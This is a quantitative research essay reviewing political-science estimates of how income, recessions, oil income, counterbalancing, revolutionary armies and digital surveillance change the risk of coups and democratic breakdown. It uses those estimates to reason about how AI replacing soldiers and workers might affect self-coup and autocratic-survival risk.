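The $6,055 benchmark, in 1985 prices, no longer marks the highest income at which a democracy has broken down. Allowing for US inflation, it is about $11,000 to $13,000 in 2011 prices. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) lists breakdowns at roughly twice that level: Turkey in 2018 at $19,000, Malaysia in 2014 at $22,000 and Hungary in 2018 at $26,000. Each case comes from a different rating project or pair of projects, and the projects disagree about which countries failed. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* gives a different list of the wealthiest democracies to revert to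 autocracy: Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand.

In Hungary and Turkey, elected leaders weakened the courts and the press while still holding elections. The old threshold has therefore failed mainly for takeovers by people already in office, which matters for forecasting self-coups.

A weaker version of the claim has survived. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao studied democracies from 1920 to 2019 and found that affluent ones remain very likely to endure, with a few outliers such as Turkey. They limit this finding to countries whose wealth comes from industry, not oil or minerals. Treisman found that, excluding foreign occupations, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. The Polity rating project stopped counting the United States as a democracy in 2020, which would break both records, but Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent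 with Polity's own rules.

More recent events give some reason for caution. South Korea's income per person was far above $26,000 when President Yoon declared martial law in 2024, so high income did not prevent the attempt. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have given reason to expect backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. Backsliding may make a later breakdown easier, though it is not itself a breakdown.

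### Rates for rich, long-established democracies

Treisman also estimated the annual hazard for a country with the income, growth and political history of the United States in 2018. The answer depends heavily on whose definition of democracy he used:

| Rating project | Event | Estimated annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | Falls below 6 on a scale from −10 to 10 | 0.04% |
| Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) | Stops being an electoral democracy | 0.07% |
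| Freedom House | Loses its "free" rating | 0.6% |
| Lexical Index | Stops holding competitive elections with near-universal suffrage | 0.00002% |

The illustrative baseline of 0.05% a year falls between the first two estimates. These cover every route to breakdown, so the hazard of a coup or self-coup alone should be somewhat lower. The Lexical Index estimate implies one failure in five million years, which is far more precise than two centuries of data can support. Even excluding that estimate, the others differ by a factor of 15.

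With no failures in 736 years, the raw record is consistent with a risk of up to about 0.4% a year (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is eight times the illustrative baseline. A risk of 1% a year is very unlikely, because at that rate we would expect about seven of these democracies to have fallen.

A multiplier of 20 would raise the illustrative country's risk to exactly that 1%. Treisman's comparisons from the Polity data help show how large a change this is. Greece in 1949 was the safest democracy in the data that later failed, and its hazard was nearly five times that of the United States in 2018. Germany's hazard in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, was 115 times the American figure, and Chile's in 1972 was 234 times. Multiplying the American hazard by 20 would therefore make it about four times Greece's and a sixth of Germany's. The published version, *How Great is the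 Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), still finds the probability of an American breakdown extremely low.

This estimate is low partly because the United States has long been a democracy. By Polity's measure, 73% of breakdowns happened in democracies that were less than 20 years old and had incomes below $10,000. Treisman cites work by Svolik showing that a democracy's chances of survival improve sharply after about 20 years. The American baseline should therefore not be used for a country that is rich but newly democratic.

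### How much of the gap is due to income

Much of the gap in coup risk between rich and poor countries probably comes from other factors that vary with income. Meyersson lists weak institutions, a politically powerful military and social conflict among the factors that can both cause coups and hold back development. Coups may also damage the economy, so some countries may be poor partly because they have had so many coups.

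Treisman's models show how much the ratio shrinks when some of these factors are held equal. In the Polity version, raising the natural logarithm of income by 1 (multiplying income by about 2.7) multiplies the hazard by 0.54. Between two democracies whose incomes differ by a factor of 20, the ratio of hazards is then

0.54^(−ln 20) = 6.3

This estimate compares countries with the same growth rate, years as a democracy and number of past breakdowns. When Treisman adds inequality, oil income and state capacity (the government's ability to administer the country), the income effect mostly disappears. In the four versions that give usable estimates, the figure for income ranges from 0.70 to 1.23, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. This does not prove that income is irrelevant, because state capacity and income are so closely correlated (0.86) that the data cannot separate their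 effects.

Another way to deal with lasting differences between countries is to compare each country with itself over time. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* tests whether regimes change more often when a country's income is above its own long-run average. The correlation between income and moves to or from democracy disappears once fixed differences between countries are removed. *Income and Democracy*, a related study, notes that a third factor may determine both a country's regime and its potential for growth. Other researchers disagree, and Treisman cites studies that found a causal effect of development by using variation in income that politics should not influence.

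Latin America is an exception even to the simple correlation between income and democracy. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income had only a modest effect there between 1945 and 1996, since some poor democracies survived and some fairly rich ones fell. Argentina matters a great deal to the evidence on richer democracies, because Przeworski and Limongi found only five democracies outside Argentina that had fallen at incomes above $3,000.

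### What a 10% fall in income does

To compare studies of recessions, suppose a country's growth rate is 10 percentage points lower for one year than it would otherwise have been. That is a severe shock for most countries. In the worst year of the Great Depression, US output fell by about 13%.

Goemans, whose competing-risks study gave the figure of 8.1 for military defeat, also estimated the effect of economic growth on irregular removal. The coefficient is −2.775 with a standard error of 0.489, and the units are not given. If growth were in percentage points, a single point less would multiply the hazard by exp(2.775), or 16, and ten points would multiply it by about a trillion. Growth must therefore be a fraction, with 10% entered as 0.10. The multiplier is then

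exp(2.775 × 0.10) = 1.32

with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.45.

Treisman's hazard ratio for democratic breakdown is 0.92 for each extra point of growth, so growth ten points lower implies a hazard 0.92^(−10) = 2.3 times as high, with an interval of about 1.7 to 3.0. For coups against democracies alone, the multiplier is 2.1 in the Polity data, 2.9 in the Freedom House data and 4.0 in the Lexical Index. For elected leaders dismantling democracy, it is close to 2 in all three datasets.

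The same model estimates the effect of an income shock separately from the effect of the income level. If income falls by 10% and never recovers, the lower level alone multiplies the hazard by 0.54^(−0.105), or 1.07. The hazard is 2.3 times as high in the first year, plus a small extra effect from the lower level, and only 1.07 times as high in each later year. Over a decade, the hazard averages about 1.2 times what it would have been, which would raise the ten-year probability in the illustrative country from 0.50% to 0.60%.

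Przeworski and Limongi also found that the effect was brief, and that growth more than a year earlier made no difference. In their data, democracies fell at an annual rate of 5.2% after incomes declined and 1.6% after they grew, a ratio of 3.3. Part of that difference was due to income level, because recessions were more common in poor countries, where democracies were fragile anyway. Comparing democracies only with others in the same income band lowers the average ratio to 2.3.

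No democracy above the $6,055 threshold fell after a recession. The article's text gives 252 recession years, but its table shows only about 135. With no failures in 135 years, the hazard could still be as high as 2.2% a year, so the record does not show that rich democracies are immune to economic crises.

#### Studies that use the weather

Investors who expect a coup may leave the country, so coup risk can cause a recession as well as result from one. Official GDP figures for poor countries also contain large errors. Researchers deal with both problems by using an instrument, which is something that changes income but should not affect politics in any other way. In farming economies, rainfall and temperature are obvious candidates.

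Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, used weather to isolate temporary shocks to income. Growth rates in four standard GDP datasets agreed poorly, with correlations of only 0.49 to 0.78. Without instruments, a fall in growth of 6 to 8 points raised the estimated probability of a coup attempt by only 0.08 to 0.6 percentage points. With weather as the instrument, the estimated increase was 9 to 11 percentage points.

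The multiplier depends on the baseline risk. Scaled up to a 10-point fall, the weather estimate adds about 14 percentage points to the annual risk. From a baseline of about 4%, the world average, the risk rises to 18%, a multiplier of 4.5. With a baseline of 8%, which is plausible for the poor agricultural countries where the weather matters most, the multiplier is 2.8. The same conversion gives multipliers of 1.03 to 1.2 for the estimates without instruments.

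Two other studies used similar methods to study moves towards democracy. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that in sub-Saharan Africa a temporary 1% fall in income raised the probability of a democratic transition by 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, a 10% fall would add 13 points, which would multiply a baseline of 2% a year, the average for dictatorships in Przeworski and Limongi's data, by about 7. *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) used weather and commodity prices as instruments in 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. It also found that slower growth makes a move towards democracy more likely in the short run, and that contractions caused by bad weather matter most.

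These multipliers are larger than the others, but there are good reasons to treat them as upper estimates. Bad weather usually changes national income by much less than 10%, so the conversion extrapolates well beyond the shocks studied. A drought also raises food prices and drives people into cities, which could cause unrest even if GDP stayed the same. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, found that rainfall-related protests in African cities made coup attempts more likely, and Kim found that protests also account for part of the effect of income. Later data have not always confirmed results based on rainfall. Ciccone reexamined a well-known finding linking low rainfall to civil conflict and found no relationship in the latest data.

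#### The estimates side by side

In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, Galetovic and Sanhueza found that a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt in an autocracy by 47%, while the level of income had only a weak effect. If a typical recession means growth about 5 points below normal, a 10-point fall would multiply the probability by 1.47², or about 2.2.

Cebotari and colleagues compared the years before coups with quiet periods, using data on 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. Growth was more than 1 percentage point lower in the year before a coup, and 2 points lower in low-income countries. We can turn this into a multiplier by assuming that growth is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, s, before coups as at other times, but with a mean d points lower. A 10-point fall in growth then multiplies the odds of a coup by exp(10d/s²). With d between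 1 and 2 and s between 6 and 8, as in Kim's data, the multiplier is 1.2 to 1.7. They warn that their results are not causal.

| Source | Event | Multiplier for a 10-point fall in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans | Irregular removal of a leader | 1.3 |
| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempt | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Galetovic and Sanhueza | Coup attempt in an autocracy | About 2.2 |
| Treisman | Democratic breakdown | 2.3 |
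| Kim, no instrument | Coup attempt | 1.03 to 1.2 |
| Kim, weather as instrument | Coup attempt | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Brückner and Ciccone | Transition to democracy | About 7 |

Some researchers doubt that economic growth has any effect on coups. Krishnarajan, in *Economic growth and coup attempts*, calls the results contradictory and lists about as many studies against the link as for it. Singh, whose theory of coordination among officers implies that public discontent matters little, found no relationship between growth and coups. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that economic shocks mainly raise the risk of a mass uprising and have only a modest effect on coups. They add that rulers who see a threat coming respond with purges or concessions, which prevents many of the coups and uprisings that a recession might have caused.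 The multipliers in the table therefore measure the danger that remains after rulers have reacted.

These studies suggest a multiplier of about 1.3 to 2.5 for one year, with perhaps 5 as a high estimate for poor countries. The larger ratios of 21 and 90 come from comparisons between countries, which make it much harder to isolate the effect of income. Kim's estimate grew when he used an instrumental variable, so better methods do not always give smaller numbers.

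For rich countries, even the lower range may be too high. Cebotari and colleagues found that economic shocks barely change the probability of a coup where institutions and living standards are strong. Svolik (2008) similarly used a split-population model of democratic reversals and found that income level helps determine whether a democracy becomes secure, while recessions affect only the timing of failure in insecure democracies.

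### Whether AI replacement is more like poverty or a recession

AI replacement would last, as differences in income level do. At Treisman's rate, growth would have to fall by 36 percentage points to multiply the hazard by 20 for a single year. Keeping the hazard that high for a decade would take a collapse of that size every year, so recessions can't justify a lasting multiplier of 20.

The gap between rich and poor countries is the only benchmark here that is both lasting and that large. But a rich country that automated its army would keep its schools, courts, tax offices and habits of government. To justify a multiplier of 20 by this comparison, a forecaster would have to believe that human cooperation accounts for nearly all of the difference in coup risk between the poorest and richest countries. If it accounts for a share k of the difference, measured in logarithms, then removing it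 multiplies the hazard by 21^k:

| Share of the gap due to human cooperation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.1 |
| One half | 4.6 |
| All of it | 21 |

Nobody has measured this share, but one version of modernisation theory gives cooperation a central role. Przeworski and Limongi describe its argument that production in a developed economy needs the active cooperation of employees, who gain some independence and private knowledge, so a dictator can no longer run the country by command. AI that did the employees' work could reverse this. But they found little evidence that development brings dictatorships down, because several lasted for many years at high incomes, as in Singapore, East Germany and Taiwan. This is a reason to doubt that the share is close to 1.

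The calculation does not give an upper limit, though, because soldiers can refuse orders even in the poorest countries. Full replacement by AI could in principle raise a country's risk above anything in the data.

AI would also change the rewards of power, which matter in Kim's theory. Kim argues that a permanent loss of income makes a coup easier but leaves less to seize, while a temporary loss makes it easier without reducing the prize. Consistent with this, he found that lasting oil price shocks had little effect on coups. AI replacement could make a self-coup easier and also enlarge the prize, because whoever controlled the machines would control much of what they produced. The weak effect of lasting income shocks is therefore not a good reason to expect a weak effect from AI. Przeworski and Limongi's argument about the destruction caused by fighting also suggests that AI could raise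 coup risk, since obedient machines might take a capital city before anyone could destroy much.

If AI made countries richer, the effect of income level could partly offset these risks. If Treisman's estimate of 0.54 is causal, doubling income would multiply the hazard of democratic breakdown by 0.65. But the new income might come from machines that a few people own, which could make it similar to oil or mineral rents, and Brownlee and Miao's finding does not extend to countries that live on those rents.

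Mass unemployment could also occur while GDP rises. Every estimate in this section uses national income, so a forecaster who entered an automating economy's growth rate into Treisman's model would get a lower risk of breakdown even in a year when millions of people lost their wages.

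## Rulers who already needed fewer people

Some rulers have reduced their need for soldiers, police or workers without AI. Oil revenue lets a government fund itself without taxing its citizens much, and a second armed force gives a ruler some protection if the army turns disloyal. Leaders who fought their way to power bring their own army with them. More recently, digital surveillance has taken over some of the work of informers and police. Military defeat and recession, by contrast, give people reasons to remove a ruler without reducing the number of soldiers, police and workers the ruler needs.

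Nearly all the research on these rulers measures how long autocrats or their regimes last, so the expected multiplier is below 1.

### Oil income

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) examines whether oil income helps dictatorships last. Its data cover 4,138 country-years of autocratic rule in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, 2.2% of the dictatorships gave way to democracy and 2.4% to a new dictatorship, as when officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969.

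The study separates two comparisons. One is between countries with different average oil incomes, such as Kuwait and Jordan. The other is between years in the same country when oil income was above or below its own average. Oil income is in natural logarithms, so one unit means about 2.7 times as much per person. The published coefficients convert into these multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

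| How the dictatorship ended | Oil income 2.7 times the country's own average | Average oil income 2.7 times another country's |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a new dictatorship | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.93) | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| Became a democracy | 0.96 (0.66 to 1.40) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) |
| Any breakdown | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.99) |

(These are yearly odds ratios, which can serve as hazard ratios here.)

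Oil-rich dictatorships become democracies less often than oil-poor ones, but a country does not become noticeably less likely to democratise when its oil income rises. Rising oil income does seem to reduce the hazard from rival autocrats. A tenfold increase, which is about two standard deviations of the changes within countries, multiplies that hazard by 0.45 (interval 0.24 to 0.85).

This result is odd if oil protects rulers by freeing them from taxpayers, because taxpayers' demands should matter most for democratisation. Dictatorships spend more on their armed forces when oil income rises, and the article suggests that this spending may explain the result by deterring coups. A ruler with oil needs workers less but still needs soldiers, and can pay them better. The multiplier of 0.71 therefore partly measures how much rulers gain by buying soldiers' cooperation, which AI replacement would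 make unnecessary.

#### Whether oil causes the difference

Oil income may depend on political stability as well as contribute to it. In Angola, oil income rose steadily after the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi died in 2002, although known reserves did not grow. In their supplement, Wright and colleagues estimate that his death accounts for a rise of roughly 32% in oil income between 2003 and 2006, apart from the effect of higher world prices. Investors who expect a regime to survive may pump more oil, which would make oil appear to protect regimes more than it does.

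To reduce this problem, they used a country's known reserves five years earlier as an instrument for its oil income. Without the instrument, one extra unit of oil income lowers the yearly risk of replacement by a new dictatorship by 0.92 percentage points. With the instrument, the reduction is 0.72 points, and the estimate is much less certain. Starting from the average risk of 2.4%, a 0.72-point reduction is a multiplier of 0.70, with an interval from 0.31 to 1.09. Known reserves also depend partly on politics, because companies must explore to find oil, and they prefer to explore where they trust the government to last.

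The result also depends somewhat on the Middle East and North Africa. Without that region, the multiplier is 0.75, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.04.

Lucas and Richter, in *State hydrocarbon rents, authoritarian survival and the onset of democracy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted only the oil and gas money that reached the government. More of this money made democratisation less likely by reducing citizens' tax burden, but it did not appear to lower the risk of removal by rival elites. If they are right, oil money makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers but does little to protect the ruler from soldiers.

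Wright and Frantz (2017), in *How oil income and missing hydrocarbon rents data influence autocratic survival*, traced the disagreement to gaps in the new data. Lucas and Richter had filled these gaps with zeros, which treated governments with missing records as if they had no oil. Wright and Frantz used a placebo test to show that this biased the estimates. When they instead used multiple imputation, which estimates several plausible values for each missing figure, the effect on democratisation disappeared and the effect on replacement by a new dictatorship returned.

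Their objection to the zeros is convincing, although they were also defending their own earlier finding. When oil income rises 2.7 times, a forecaster can reasonably multiply the hazard that another autocrat takes over by about 0.7, though the true multiplier may be 1. For democratisation, 1 is the better estimate.

### A second armed force

Many rulers create armed organisations outside the army's chain of command, such as presidential guards, militias and paramilitary police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The ruler still depends on armed people, but needs only some of them to stay loyal.

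De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used 16 case studies and yearly data on countries' security forces to estimate separately how counterbalancing affects coup attempts and their success. She found that attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, according to a summary of the article by Hamilton College, where she teaches.

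That result fits poorly with the theory that plotters weigh their chances, because if counterbalancing lowers the probability of success, some plotters should give up. It also gives reason to doubt large AI multipliers, which depend on the claim that refusal deters many plotters for each one it defeats. But the result does not rule out deterrence, because a second force can also anger the army. If it deters some officers and provokes others, the total number of attempts may stay the same.

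De Bruin's explanation of why the attempts fail matters for AI. Dividing the armed forces could make a plot harder to coordinate, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet. It could also give some soldiers a reason to resist, because a junta would probably disband a force created to protect the old ruler. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, reports that the case studies supported the resistance explanation much more than the coordination one.

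A ruler who buys robots will not necessarily get the benefit that counterbalancing has had in the past, because robots have no jobs to lose. A well-secured robot force might still resist a coup more reliably than any human guard.

#### A rough multiplier

Neither the article's abstract nor the review gives a coefficient, but the cases allow a rough calculation. Four of the 16 attempts (25%) succeeded, compared with about half of all attempts worldwide, which gives a multiplier of 0.5 on the probability of success. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 52%, and the multiplier anywhere from 0.15 to 1.05. De Bruin used the cases to examine how counterbalancing works, and they may not be typical, so even this range understates the uncertainty.

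If attempts stay as frequent as before, counterbalancing also halves the hazard of a successful coup, but if they double, the ruler gains nothing.

Coup attempts are most likely to increase soon after a ruler creates a new counterweight, and De Bruin found a higher risk of an attempt in the following year. The increase came from new militias and intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies fit this only partly. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police forces and stayed in power, while Modibo Keïta built a militia in Mali and fell to a coup in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah, however, created a presidential guard in Ghana and fell to a coup in 1966.

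In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin says that counterbalancing can sometimes provoke coup attempts. According to the review, she could not rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

#### When rulers dare to do it

*Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (Sudduth 2017) provides evidence against that alternative. Sudduth combined several indicators of soldiers' willingness and ability to stage a coup into one measure of risk, and found that rulers made fewer efforts to weaken the army as the risk rose. Most earlier researchers had assumed the opposite. Sudduth argued that an army strong enough to stage a coup can deter the ruler from trying to weaken it.

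If rulers mostly create new forces when they feel safe, a rise in coup attempts the next year looks more like a reaction to the new force than a danger the ruler had foreseen. This inference is only moderately strong because the two studies do not measure exactly the same policies. Sudduth's result also means that rulers with counterbalanced armies may have been safer to begin with, which would make counterbalancing look more effective than it is.

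This selection would probably affect AI replacement too. Autocrats may be able to replace their troops only if they already dominate the generals. Early data on automated autocracies could then show very few coups partly because the rulers who automated were already secure. Endangered rulers may still get a chance to automate after a failed coup, when the army may be less able to resist. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines that period and how dictators manage to divide their forces despite the risk of retaliation.

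Some researchers doubt that counterbalancing prevents coups. A reviewer of De Bruin's book, writing on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, said his own research had left him unimpressed by counterbalancing's record, and he wanted to see whether her result on coup success holds with other measures. De Bruin also found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil wars when a ruler has an armed counterweight. In the Dominican Republic, the 1963 coup was bloodless, but the 1965 coup led to a civil war. Two automated forces with different commanders might have the same problem, since each would fire on the other if ordered to.

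### Armies that came to power with the ruler

Some rulers win power in a violent revolution or a rebellion, and their own fighters become the state's armed forces. These rulers need as many soldiers as other rulers do, but their soldiers have more reason to obey.

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compares revolutionary regimes with all other authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. It argues that violent social revolutions provoke extraordinary military threats, and that fighting these threats creates a cohesive party and a loyal security force. The revolutionaries also destroy rival centres of power. Regimes in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam lasted for more than half a century despite foreign pressure, poor economic performance and disastrous policies.

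Their supplement reports Cox models with 300 breakdowns. The first gives revolutionary regimes a coefficient of −1.399 with a standard error of 0.334, or a multiplier of 0.25. Other versions show how far the result depends on particular cases:

| Comparison | Multiplier for breakdown | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary regimes and all others | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Regimes within the same country | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.75 |
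| Including Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Without the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Without those six, and holding regime type equal | 0.71 | 0.32 to 1.55 |

The Finnish and Hungarian revolutionary governments fell too quickly to enter the main dataset, which requires a regime to be in power at the start of the next calendar year. Leaving out such failures makes revolutions look more protective, so 0.35 is arguably a fairer figure than 0.25. But the main estimate of 0.25 is more suitable for comparisons with an established autocrat, because a revolution that might collapse within months is not a close parallel.

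Removing the six longest-lived regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria) is a deliberately harsh test, since dropping the best survivors from one group always makes that group look worse. It still shows that much of the effect comes from a few countries. Controlling for regime type is also harsh, because revolutions tend to create ruling parties, which are part of the reason these regimes last.

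The same supplement also provides a check on the oil results. In its main version with an oil term, tenfold higher oil and gas production per person multiplies the hazard of breakdown by 0.89 (interval 0.78 to 1.01). This estimate mixes differences between countries with changes over time, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.45 for replacement by a new dictatorship. But it suggests oil protects regimes much less than an army with revolutionary origins does.

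#### Breakdowns and coups

The effect on coup attempts is smaller. Among 270 country-years with at least one attempt, Lachapelle and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.563, or a multiplier of 0.57 (interval 0.34 to 0.97). Revolutionary regimes therefore break down about a quarter as often as others but face more than half as many years with coup attempts. Coup attempts against them may fail more often, or these regimes may be better protected against uprisings and elections than against their own officers.

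A coup can also remove a ruler but leave the regime in place. *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* (Kim and Sudduth 2021) divides 310 coup attempts against autocrats between 1946 and 2010 into 193 that aimed to change the regime and 117 that aimed only to replace the leader. In 1965 Algeria's defence minister, Houari Boumediene, overthrew President Ahmed Ben Bella, but the revolutionary regime continued. Because a durable regime does not necessarily protect its leader, a forecaster should not use 0.25 as a multiplier for the survival of one ruler.

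#### Obedience or partnership

Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* studies African regimes founded by rebels, whether or not the rebels tried to transform society. Its logit model also happens to give a coefficient of −1.399 for breakdown, with a standard error of 0.356, which means a multiplier of 0.25 (interval 0.12 to 0.50). The multiplier for successful coups is 0.28 (interval 0.12 to 0.66). The effect on breakdown remains when Meng and Paine drop the rebel regimes that Lachapelle and colleagues classify as revolutionary, so a social revolution does not seem to be necessary.

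Countries that had rebellions may differ from others in ways that affect stability, so Meng and Paine used climate as an instrument for rebellion. Europeans settled where they could farm, and settlers resisted majority rule, which led to wars of liberation. All seven African territories with the largest European population shares had a major liberation war, compared with four of the next ten and one of the 25 with the smallest shares.

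Using the instrument, Meng and Paine estimate that rebel origins lower the yearly risk of breakdown by about 9 percentage points. Their other estimates imply that the yearly risk in non-rebel regimes is only about 6%, so it cannot fall by 9 points. The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also depends on the assumption that farmland suitable for Europeans affects stability only through liberation wars. They calculate that the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level if about 30% of the land's effect came through other channels. That is possible, because settlers also left behind railways, commercial farms and unequal land ownership.

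Meng and Paine disagree with Lachapelle and colleagues about why these regimes last. They doubt that African rebels could transform the countryside or destroy all rival power centres, and they find no sign that civil society was weaker under rebel regimes. Eleven of the 21 rebel regimes faced a major armed challenge within five years, and these were about as durable as the ten that did not. This is evidence against the idea that early threats unify such regimes.

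Their own explanation is that rebel leaders can safely share power with commanders they fought beside. Rebel regimes were 15 to 29 percentage points more likely to have appointed a defence minister, depending on which factors the model controls for. Many of these ministers had been important in the war. Sebhat Ephrem, who led strategy for Eritrea's rebels, held the post from 1995 to at least 2017. Commanders who share power have a stake in the regime and the means to defend it.

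This disagreement affects what a forecaster can infer about AI. If rebel armies protect regimes because their soldiers obey, obedient machines should provide similar protection, perhaps more. If the protection comes from rulers sharing power with trusted commanders, a ruler who uses machines to sideline those commanders loses it, and the multiplier of 0.25 would be a poor guide to automation.

Obedience probably matters in both accounts, since a ruler can share power with commanders only if they do not use it against him. But sharing power does not always protect the ruler. Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe appointed a wartime colleague, Emmerson Mnangagwa, as defence minister in 2009, and Mnangagwa replaced him as president after the army intervened in 2017. Machines that obeyed only Mugabe could have prevented this, though his colleagues might have acted earlier if they had known the machines were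 coming.

### Surveillance that replaces informers and police

Digital surveillance is the only factor here that already involves AI. The best-known study of its effect on protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues. It matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that had bought more later had less unrest than they otherwise would have.

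Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate cause from effect. People protest more in fine weather, and that increase should be smaller where surveillance works. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of places with many and few cameras. However, the study measured local unrest in one country, whose regime never came close to falling during the study. Fewer small protests over wages or land could leave the risk of a national uprising unchanged.

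*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, 2020) compared many autocracies and found that governments that use more digital repression face less protest and tend to use more torture and killing. Software seems to help the secret police choose targets, so the ruler still needs people to make arrests. If it simply replaced the police, we might expect physical violence to fall.

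Neither protest study provides a hazard ratio that could serve as a multiplier for authoritarian breakdown, but Svolik's data on how dictators fall suggest a limit. Public pressure accounted for only about a fifth of the removals, so surveillance that prevented all of those and changed nothing else would give a multiplier of about 0.8. To lower the risk further, a ruler would have to watch insiders as well as crowds, as Soviet-backed regimes did.

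Using software to monitor officers might provoke fewer coup attempts than the new intelligence services in De Bruin's data did, because software would not create another large organisation that competes with the army for money and influence. Officers could still resent the monitoring.

### How much dependence remained

Every ruler in these studies still relied on people for most of the work of government:

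| Factor | Event | Multiplier | People the ruler still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil income 2.7 times as high | Replacement by a new dictatorship | 0.7, possibly 1 | Soldiers, police and officials |
| Counterbalancing | Success of a coup attempt | About 0.5, very uncertain | Soldiers in at least one loyal force |
| Revolutionary origins | Authoritarian breakdown | 0.25 to 0.5 | A party and an army |
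| Rebel origins in Africa | Successful coup | 0.28 | Wartime commanders |
| Digital surveillance | Authoritarian breakdown | No estimate | Police to make arrests, and soldiers |

Full AI replacement could therefore reduce an autocrat's hazard by more than any one of these factors did. But multiplying the table's figures together would not give a valid estimate, because they describe different events and some of the effects overlap. Better-paid soldiers, a loyal guard and a revolutionary army all work largely by making a coup less attractive or less likely to succeed, so multiplying their effects would count some prevented coups more than once.

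Even partial effects can greatly extend a regime's life. Lachapelle and colleagues record 300 breakdowns in 5,723 regime-years, an average hazard of about 5.2% a year. If that rate were constant, half of all regimes would fall within 13 years. A multiplier of 0.25 would lower the hazard to 1.3% and lengthen that period to about 54 years. The multiplier's interval of 0.13 to 0.48 gives a range of about 28 to 100 years.

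### Why these multipliers do not apply to self-coups

These figures describe what happens to autocrats, so they are of little use for estimating how often an elected president seizes extra power. At most, they indicate how long the resulting regime might last.

Even if loyal forces reduce breakdown to a quarter of its usual rate, there is no good reason to expect them to make self-coups four times as common. Judges, legislators and electoral officials play a much larger part in stopping a self-coup than in bringing down an autocracy, and none of the studies measures what happens when they lose their influence.

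Democratic armies also differ from rebel and revolutionary forces, which fought, often for years, for the leaders they later served. A democratic president takes command of soldiers who joined under the constitution and will probably serve the next president too. No president in the evidence suddenly acquired a revolutionary army while still facing independent courts and a free press.

Counterbalancing could have opposite effects on the two risks. A second armed force protects an autocrat against the first. In a democracy, police or regional forces outside the president's direct command could refuse to support a self-coup. If AI brought all these forces under one command, that obstacle would disappear. The historical multiplier of about 0.5 does not capture this change, because it comes from rulers who divided their forces.

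## Whether the proportional-hazards form fits

Nearly all the benchmarks from lost wars, recessions, oil income and revolutionary armies are hazard ratios or figures converted into them. A forecaster who picks a multiplier for AI by comparing it with these benchmarks also accepts the assumptions of the Cox formula behind them, which are that the ratio stays constant over time, that it multiplies low and high baseline risks by the same factor, and that the effect of partial replacement follows an exponential curve. Applying the ratio to a new country adds the assumption that it resembles the countries in the data. Each assumption can fail independently, and some failures would change a forecast far more than others.

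### A multiplier that fades within a few years

Leaders who take power by force are more likely to lose it by force, but mainly at the start. Goemans estimated this effect in the same model of irregular removal that gave the multiplier for military defeat. He tested every variable for a constant ratio and let those that failed the test change with time in office. Irregular entry was one of them. With t in days since the leader took power, its multiplier is

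exp(6.748 − 0.929 ln t)

| Time in office | Multiplier for irregular entry |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 36 |
| 1 year | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 0.8 |

On the first day ln t is 0, so the formula gives exp(6.748), or about 850. The main coefficient on its own describes only that day, but anyone who ignored the time term would report 850 as the effect. Licht (2011), in *Change Comes with Time*, warns that adding a time interaction is more than a statistical repair because it changes what a result means.

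Treating this effect as constant would greatly overstate the risk. In the illustrative country with a baseline hazard of 0.05% a year, a multiplier of 3.6 throughout the decade would raise the ten-year probability from 0.50% to 1.8%. If the multiplier instead takes the formula's value at the end of each year, it averages 1.1 over the decade and the probability is 0.55%.

Usurpers' early danger outweighs any later advantage they have over leaders who came to power by the rules. In Goemans's survival table, 67% of irregular entrants in mixed regimes avoid irregular removal for five years, compared with 77% of regular entrants. The figure of 0.8 after five years seems to show that usurpers eventually become safer, but *Quantifying Change Over Time* (2018) notes that a coefficient can change sign, even significantly, without reversing the overall effect. The 0.8 is also uncertain, and calculating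 an interval for it requires the covariance between the two coefficients, which the published table omits.

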